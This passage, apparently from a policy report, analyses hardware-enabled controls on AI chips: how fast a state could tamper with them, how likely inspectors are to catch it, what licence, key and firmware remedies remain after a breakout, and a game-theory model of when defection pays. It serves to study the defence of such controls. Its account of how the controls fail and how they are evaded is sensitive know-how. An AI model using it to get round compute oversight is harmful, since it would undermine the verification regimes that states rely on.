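A host that alters 100 chips a day would finish a run at the MIRI limit in about 15 days, with 1,500 altered chips. The largest run would take 340 days and 34,000 chips. The time needed falls with the square root of the rate, so a host that works ten times as fast finishes only about three times sooner. These are minimum times because they assume that a training run can absorb new chips as they arrive and that no chips are ruined.

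Nobody has publicly shown that 100 chips a day is achievable, so the rate is only an illustration. Cost may be a better guide. The main attacker Petrie considers is a secret project with $1 billion. Spread over 34,000 chips, that is about $29,000 each, slightly less than an H100 cost in mid-2025. If tampering cost more than $29,000 per chip, the project couldn't afford the largest run and might do better to look for smuggled chips that never had controls. For a run of 10^24 FLOP, however, it could spend over $650,000 per chip.

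The slow pace gives inspectors an opportunity to detect tampering. If they examined one chip in 1,000 near the end of the largest run and always recognised tampering, they would almost certainly find an altered chip. If they recognised it only 1% of the time, their chance of finding one would be about 29%.

Regular inspections would do better. Suppose inspectors examine a new sample of one chip in 1,000 every 30 days. If they recognise every altered chip they examine, they have a 95% chance of finding tampering on the first visit, when 3,000 chips have been altered and 310 days of the run remain. If they recognise only 1% of the altered chips they examine, their cumulative chance of finding tampering passes 50% on the seventh visit, with 130 days left, and reaches 86% by the eleventh. These figures assume that the examinations are independent and that the host's method leaves a detectable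 mark.

A run of 10^24 FLOP would usually finish between two monthly visits. Even a visit on the run's last day would have only a 78% chance of exposing it with perfect recognition, and a 1.5% chance with poor recognition. A host would need far fewer chips for some purposes. Aarne and Petrie note that extracting a powerful model from protected hardware might require only one compromised device, and a sample of one in 1,000 would almost certainly miss it.

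Inspectors also have to know where the chips are. Aarne and Petrie think that a dispersed regime could do without a chip register only if its devices were perfectly tamper-proof, could always block violations, and faced no competition from uncontrolled chips. They consider it very unlikely that all three conditions will hold when states first rely on the technology.

### How mature the defences are

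In January 2024 CNAS estimated that leading chip firms could develop adequate hardware security in 18 months to four years. It proposed starting with firmware on existing chips, then making chips tamper-evident, and finally working towards tamper-proofing. MIRI and a later forum post, *Can Hardware Save Us from Software*, cite a table in the full report that gives separate estimates for each stage. The post roughly matches each stage to one level of adversary.

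| Adversary | Matching defence | Development time, as estimated in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Minimally adversarial | Firmware on existing chips | Months |
| Covertly adversarial | Tamper-evident chips with inspections | 2–5 years |
| Openly adversarial | Tamper-proof chips | 4–8 years |

In late 2025 MIRI knew of no significant progress since the CNAS report and treated the two to five years as still to come. It thought refitting existing chips might take another one or two years if governments were already tracking them. Counting from November 2025, that would put the covert level between late 2028 and late 2032. Replacing old chips with new ones could take longer, since CNAS allowed four years for wide deployment. Scher and Thiergart are more optimistic and expect a secure processor and tamper-proof enclosure for existing chips to take one to three years. They expect more secure new chips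 to take two to five years, including the time to replace most of the old ones.

Work since 2024 has been modest. FlexHEG developers demonstrated an early prototype in November 2024, the same month their projects received about $4 million. *Can Hardware Save Us from Software* later found no active FlexHEG projects, and blamed the high cost of hardware security and weak commercial demand. It names two start-ups still working on tamper protection. Tamper Sec is developing physical defences that operators can add to existing servers, and Earendil is developing hardware that destroys itself when someone interferes with it. Neither has published enough for outsiders to judge how close its work is to what CNAS described.

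Ansari's April 2026 assessment still lists hardware off-switches, and attestation that could withstand attack by a state, among the mechanisms that need research and development. According to the assessment, governments can require controls in nearly all advanced chips only while a few companies make those chips, and that concentration may not last much longer than the development would take.

Until more secure chips exist, states could protect the ones they have by guarding the rooms that house them. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working paper, proposes monitoring equipment that operators could add to existing AI hardware and, in principle, build from off-the-shelf parts. Guards, access controls and inspections would ensure that the equipment was correctly installed and wired, so inspectors would not have to examine the chips themselves in depth.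 The chips could stay with their owners, but foreign inspectors would need much the same access to buildings as they would if compute were consolidated.

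## Assessing what others can do after one party breaks free

Once a state has freed its chips from the limits, the other parties can try to stop those chips or free their own. In a dispersed regime, stopping the freed chips depends on licences, keys and firmware, which the breach may already have made useless. Whether the other parties can free their own chips depends on whose consent they need to change the rules on them.

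### Refusing licences and waiting

Refusing to renew a chip's licence takes effect only when the current one expires. Key holders can't reliably stop the chip sooner by sending it an order, because the owner controls what information reaches it and could block the order. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) make this point in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* and conclude that refusing renewal is the only reliable way to turn off a chip remotely. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) likewise treats refusal as a way to pause chips already in use, and names forged licences as a key risk.

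A host that planned to defect would renew every licence the day before, so the others should assume that its chips can run for a full licence term. The table below shows what 100,000 chips could do in that time under a simple licence, which limits how long a chip runs but not what it computes.

| Time left | Computing by 100,000 chips | Enough for |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP | 8 runs at the MIRI limit |
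| 6.4 days (Petrie's example) | 5.5 × 10^25 FLOP | 55 runs at the MIRI limit, but none of GPT-5's size |
| 30 days | 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP | 3 runs of GPT-5's size |
| 90 days | 7.7 × 10^26 FLOP | The largest run considered earlier, with 32 days to spare |

The last two rows match the lifetimes that Aarne and Petrie suggest for FlexHEG firmware. The first versions might last one month so that key holders could quickly correct early mistakes, and later versions might last about three months. During that time, a FlexHEG device would keep enforcing its old rules, so a host with intact devices could do only what those rules allowed or failed to catch.

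Shorter licence terms reduce the damage but make more work for honest owners, especially those who keep their chips off the internet for security. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests delivering licences to such sites through data diodes, links that let information in but not out. Petrie recommends terms of at least several days, so that a broken connection doesn't stop everyone's computing. On these figures, a term of about a week would prevent a frontier-size run at a site with 100,000 chips, but no practical term would prevent a run at the MIRI limit.

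### Revoking keys, patching firmware and recalling chips

A thief with the licence key can sign new licences, so refusing to issue licences or letting them expire would no longer work. The key holders would have to revoke the key, normally by putting a replacement in the next firmware version. The host would not install that version, but FlexHEG firmware also expires, and the device locks down when it does. A stolen licence key would therefore give the host one to three months at most, provided the firmware key was still safe. Chips with a permanent public key and no spare would not have this protection.

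A similar delay applies to patching a firmware flaw. *Technical Options* notes that even if new licences require the patch, an owner with a fresh three-month licence could ignore it for three months.

| Breach | Refusing licences | Revoking a key or patching firmware |
|---|---|---|
| Host keeps or hides chips with intact controls | Works when the current licence ends | Not needed |
| Stolen licence key | Fails | Works when the old firmware expires |
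| Stolen firmware key | Fails once the host loads its own firmware | Fails once the host loads its own firmware |
| Firmware flaw, not yet used | Works if new licences require the patch | Works when the owner installs the patch |
| Firmware flaw, already used to remove the limits | Fails | Fails |
| Physical tampering that disables the controls | Fails | Fails |

Recalling the chips would work against every breach in the table, but only if the host gave them up. Honest owners would be more likely to comply, and a recall could protect their chips against a second use of the same flaw. The process would be slow, since MIRI expects that refitting existing chips might take one or two years. If the host refused, the other parties could only impose sanctions or, if they could find the data centre, strike it.

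Remote remedies work best against a host that has taken chips without defeating their controls. Breaches that use a stolen firmware key or a flaw in the controls free the most chips at once, and they also disable the remedies that would otherwise be fastest.

### Chips that a state says are missing

A state might claim that some of its chips were lost in transit or stolen, while running them in a hidden data centre. Aarne and Petrie call this the missing chips problem. If the agreement only requires chips to report on themselves, other governments can't tell whether a loss is real, because a missing chip sends no reports in either case.

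Operating licences let the key holders respond without knowing whether a state has really lost its chips. If they refuse to license the chips, a state that has lost them gives up nothing, and a state that is lying loses the use of them when their current licences end. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a similar response, switching off the signal to any diverted batch of chips, and predicts that this would discourage diversion.

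The liar gains more when licences last longer. With 6.4-day licences, a state would need about 1,800 missing chips to complete a run of 10^24 FLOP before the chips stopped working. With 30-day licences it would need about 390, and with 90-day licences about 130. Petrie's off-switch circuits could remove even this working time, since their allowance returns to zero whenever the chip loses power, so a chip unplugged and moved to a hidden site would need a new licence on arrival.

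Licences that count clock cycles without this reset are easier to abuse. An idle chip uses up no cycles, so an owner could collect licences for months and then report the chip missing. *Technical Options* suggests requiring usage reports, which would show that a supposedly busy chip had done very little.

The other governments also need to know that nobody has secretly licensed the missing chips, which is as hard to prove as the absence of a second firmware signature. If each government licenses the chips on its own territory, the others would have to rely on the suspect's word. To let them check, at least one rival should have to sign each licence, or chips should accept only licences that appear in a public log.

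Refusing licences also depends on the controls on the missing chips still working. A state that has hidden the chips has plenty of time to work on them, and no inspector will see signs of tampering. Refusal therefore works well against a state that falsely reports chips lost, but only partly against one that can also break the controls.

### Who is still bound after a breakout

The others' second option, freeing their own chips, depends on how the agreement restrains them. Aarne and Petrie distinguish agreements that only verify what states do from agreements in which the chips enforce the rules. Under verification alone, a government can break the limits whenever it likes, but the others can stop complying as soon as they detect the breach. Under enforced rules, a government that secretly defeats the controls may be the only one free, because its rivals' chips are still restricted.

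Suppose two rivals have 500,000 H100s each. One frees all its chips overnight and starts a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which takes 11.6 days. The other detects this after a week. If only verification restrained it, it could start the same run that day and finish a week after the defector. If its chips enforced the rules and it had to alter them by hand, the run would take about 108 days, even if it altered 1,000 chips a day and used each one immediately. It would then finish more than 100 days after the defector.

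The defector could extend its lead by using the agreement's procedures. As an approver, it could shut down the others' chips by refusing to sign new firmware, and it could also veto repairs. If it had escaped through a firmware flaw, it could block the patch the others needed to protect their remaining chips.

Some proposals try to balance this power by having rivals hold keys to each other's chips. Finke describes arrangements in which any party could halt the others' AI development by withholding its key. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation*, chips would start a training run only after all parties had cryptographically approved it. Under such arrangements, each side can restrain the other equally until one breaks the controls on its own chips. From then on, the defector no longer needs the honest side's key or approval but can still withhold its own.

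### The case for enforced rules

The main advantage of enforced rules is that no party can leave just by deciding to. A new president who disliked the agreement could expel inspectors and stop sending reports, but the country's chips would still block forbidden work. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that a state able to make its own AI chips could leave gradually by producing some without controls, but others would have time to react. Enforced rules would also give smaller states a more durable promise from the great powers than a treaty alone.

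Enforced rules also make a sudden collapse less likely. Under verification alone, every party keeps large numbers of unrestricted chips that it could turn to forbidden work on the day the agreement failed. Being able to respond immediately protects each party from falling behind, but it could also start a very fast race.

Aarne and Petrie conclude that verification alone would probably be more stable, if it addressed the underlying dangers, because a defector would find it harder to build a large lead. They make an exception for cases where a few hours of rule-breaking could cause a catastrophe or win a decisive advantage, which they did not find particularly plausible in April 2025. Their conclusion also depends on verification working in nearly real time, and current methods cannot guarantee that for small runs.

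Whether enforced rules are safer than verification alone depends partly on how the chip controls are likely to fail. If a state has to break them one chip at a time, the work is slow and inspectors may catch the state doing it, so enforced rules keep much of their value. But if a single flaw or stolen key can unlock every chip overnight, enforced rules could leave honest parties much worse off than verification alone. No one has yet built hardware that could withstand a determined state, so the danger of a one-sided failure is a good reason to rely on verification first.

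Petrie and colleagues describe a compromise they call binding commitments. Each party would commit its own chips to a set of rules for a fixed time, and even the owner could not cancel the commitment early. The chips could prove to other parties that the commitment was in force. Suppose commitments last 90 days and parties promise to renew them 30 days before they expire. A government that meant to leave openly would miss the renewal date, giving the others 30 days' warning while its chips were still bound.

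Binding commitments also limit how long a one-sided failure can last. If a party secretly broke its controls just after everyone had renewed, the others would wait up to 90 days for their own commitments to lapse, but would not need the defector's signature. Shorter commitments would reduce that wait but leave less time for warning.

### Freeing the chips at declared sites

A consolidated regime resembles verification alone, because each host controls the buildings on its territory and can free its own chips. If China expelled the inspectors and began a forbidden run, the United States could do the same. By the earlier estimates, a host whose own people run its sites could start training within one day to three weeks. Technical obstacles would therefore not delay either side for long, though political hesitation could easily last longer.

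This symmetry applies only to states with their own sites. A small member that had moved its chips abroad could not free them. A host might also start later if inspectors had required slow connections between its chips.

On-chip controls at declared sites could bring the asymmetry back. If the MIRI draft's executive council could disable chips remotely, the United States or China could presumably veto an order against itself but support one against anyone else. If either also defeated the controls on its own chips, the combined regime would have the same one-sided weakness as a dispersed one.

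Responding in kind would also defeat the purpose of the agreement. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that leaders might have to weigh the risk that a covert project builds superintelligence against the risk of cancelling the agreement and building it themselves. For someone who thinks superintelligence would probably kill everyone no matter who built it, a second race would not solve the problem. The threat to resume development is still a useful deterrent, but carrying it out would increase the danger.

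If the evidence is unclear, an accused host could instead switch off its chips. Scher and Thiergart describe unplugging a data centre from both its main and backup power. Other parties could probably confirm this without entering the site, from its power draw and perhaps from thermal images. Unplugging only the AI servers would spare other customers, and cameras or inspectors could confirm that those servers were unplugged. Both methods need the host's cooperation, but an innocent host could use them to reassure its rivals within hours.

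### When defection pays

Aarne and Petrie use a simple model to estimate when a government would gain by defecting. Two rivals cooperate, and each values continued cooperation at 1. If one defects, the other detects it and both race. The model uses three quantities:

- U(W) is the value of winning the race, compared with 1 for cooperation.
- P(doom) is the chance that the race ends in a catastrophe for both sides, such as a great-power war or loss of control over AI.
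- P(W|D) is the chance that a government wins if it is the first to defect.

Losing and catastrophe are both worth 0. The defector gets U(W) only if the race avoids catastrophe, which has a probability of 1 − P(doom), and it then wins, which has a probability of P(W|D). Its expected payoff is the product of the three terms. Defection does not pay if that product is less than the value of cooperation:

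U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W|D) < 1

Dividing by the first two terms gives the highest chance of winning at which cooperation is still the better choice:

P(W|D) < 1 ÷ (U(W) × (1 − P(doom)))

Aarne and Petrie suggest U(W) = 1.5 and P(doom) = 0.1. The limit is then 1 ÷ (1.5 × 0.9), or about 74%, so a government would need nearly three-to-one odds of winning before defection was worthwhile. The value of 1.5 is a compromise between a government that values territory and resources in proportion to their size, which might put winning at 2 to 10, and one content with what it has, which might put it near 1. For P(doom), they start from a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine-learning researchers, in which the median respondent gave at least a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. They raise this to 10% because an uncoordinated race would be more dangerous and could also cause lesser catastrophes.

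| Value of winning | P(doom) = 5% | P(doom) = 10% | P(doom) = 30% | P(doom) = 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 70% | 74% | 95% | Never pays |
| 2 | 53% | 56% | 71% | 83% |
| 3 | 35% | 37% | 48% | 56% |

With no head start, each side would have about a 50% chance of winning, so cooperation is unstable wherever the table shows less than 50%, even if the others detect defection at once. Fast detection under verification alone keeps P(W|D) near 50%, but a one-sided failure that left the rival's chips locked for months could raise it well above 74%. Gan's shrinking response window would also raise P(W|D), since a defector who needs less time to catch up is more likely to win before anyone responds.

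At a high enough P(doom), defection does not pay even for a government that is certain to win. Setting P(W|D) to 1 in the first inequality gives:

P(doom) > 1 − 1 ÷ U(W)

Aarne and Petrie print this condition as P(doom) > 1 ÷ U(W), which does not follow from their inequality. The printed threshold is correct only when U(W) is 2. At 1.5, it is 67% but should be 33%. The error is more serious at high values of U(W), where the printed threshold is too low. If winning is worth 4 and P(doom) is 30%, the printed condition implies that nobody would defect, but a government certain to win would expect a payoff of 4 × 0.7, or 2.8. The 74% figure is unaffected because it comes from the original inequality.

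### What the model leaves out

The model assigns losing the race the same value as a catastrophe, 0. Aarne and Petrie concede that most states would rather be conquered by humans than destroyed by AI, which makes racing less frightening and defection more tempting. If losing were worth 0.5, the 74% limit would fall to about 61%.

It also sets the value of cooperation at exactly 1, as if each government were sure that the other would keep cooperating. Suppose a government thinks there is a 20% chance that its rival will defect first, and that the rival would then have a 74% chance of winning. Cooperation is then worth about 0.87 to that government, and the limit on its own chance of winning falls to about 64%. Enforced rules could make this fear worse, because the victim of a one-sided failure would have little chance of recovering.

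Defection is also a matter of degree. A state might refuse one inspection or quietly study how to break the controls on its chips, and the others might not abandon the agreement over it. Aarne and Petrie think trust could recover from a minor violation if the defector accepted more intrusive inspections for a time, though the discovery of one secret data centre would make people suspect there were more.

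One rival may also start ahead. At U(W) = 1.5, a leader with an 80% chance of winning would stay in an agreement only if it put P(doom) above about 17%. A lagging rival could offer concessions that made cooperation more valuable to the leader. But a government with an overwhelming lead could reduce its own P(doom) by slowing down and taking more care. The model does not include this possibility, so it overstates how well fear of catastrophe deters a confident leader.

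These omissions mostly make agreements look more stable than they would be, so 74% is better read as an optimistic limit than as a forecast. A more reliable finding is that anything that lengthens the first defector's lead makes defection more attractive.

### Emergency release

The parties could prepare for a one-sided failure by writing emergency release firmware in advance that removes the limits from every party's chips. After a proven defection, the honest parties would load it and compete on equal terms. At the loading rate assumed earlier, a site with 100,000 chips would be free of the limits within a day.

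After one party breaks free, it is hard to decide who can authorise releasing the other parties' chips from the controls. In an agreement between two blocs, the defector would refuse to sign, so the other bloc's signature would have to be enough. But then either bloc could free its chips at any time by accusing the other, and the agreement would lose the main advantage of enforced rules. With more parties, a majority could authorise the release without the defector, but a majority could also use that power to leave the agreement together.

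A party might also load the release secretly on its own chips, which can't detect whether anyone else's chips have received it. Requiring the release to appear in a public log would prevent secret use, as long as the log was trustworthy. A waiting period would give the accused time to disprove the charge, but each day would add to the defector's lead if the charge was true.

Mistakes would matter as much as bad faith. If each of two blocs had a 2% chance a year of wrongly triggering the release, the chance of at least one false release in ten years would be 33%, and any false release could start a race that nobody intended. A thief who stole a signed release might free every chip at once, so key holders should not sign one until they need it.

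### Extending the old rules

Aarne and Petrie propose letting fewer approvers extend the current firmware, with one signature being enough in the simplest version. This would stop a defector from shutting down everyone else's chips. But honest countries' data centres would still run under the old limits, so the proposal would not help them catch up with a defector free of them.

Extensions could also prolong the original problem if the defector had escaped through a firmware flaw. Each extension would keep the flawed firmware in use, and the patch would still need the defector's signature. *Technical Options* would allow different kinds of update to require different numbers of signatures, so an agreement could let a majority approve repairs. But that majority might then pass off a new restriction on a rival's chips as a repair.

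The number of signatures required also affects how approvers can abuse the system. If one is enough, double signing is easy. If there are three approvers and an extension needs two, any two can withhold their signatures to get concessions from the third. Aarne and Petrie note that some people might welcome this leverage to demand more safety or a fairer sharing of benefits. It would be much less welcome during a breakout, when two colluding states could use it to shut down the only honest one.

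### A baseline of permitted computing

Petrie and colleagues suggest two kinds of permission for the permanent baseline rules. One would allow any computation in a cluster too small to be dangerous, if its outside connections were slow. The other would allow specific work that authorities had signed as safe, such as running an approved model with its safeguards in place.

If authorities signed the most popular models, most chips that serve users could run without a licence. A hostile key holder could then do much less harm, because hospitals and businesses would keep their existing AI services. But their country still could not train a frontier model while the defector was doing so. Aarne and Petrie expect major states to reject a baseline that kept them out of frontier research indefinitely.

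Each permission could be abused. If the baseline allowed clusters of 16 H100s, one cluster could perform about 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP in 90 days, roughly an eighth of the MIRI limit. An owner with thousands of clusters would try to link them, and the permanent limit on outside connections would have to prevent this even as distributed training methods need less and less communication.

Permission to run a particular model cannot be withdrawn either, although people may discover only years later that the model is dangerous. Petrie and colleagues also warn that states could undermine the common rules if they can sign these permissions themselves. A government might approve a program that is described as a weather simulation but can also train a model, and its chips would then accept that program even after every licence had expired. Requiring rival states to sign each permission would make this harder,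 but would also let a rival refuse permission for harmless work.
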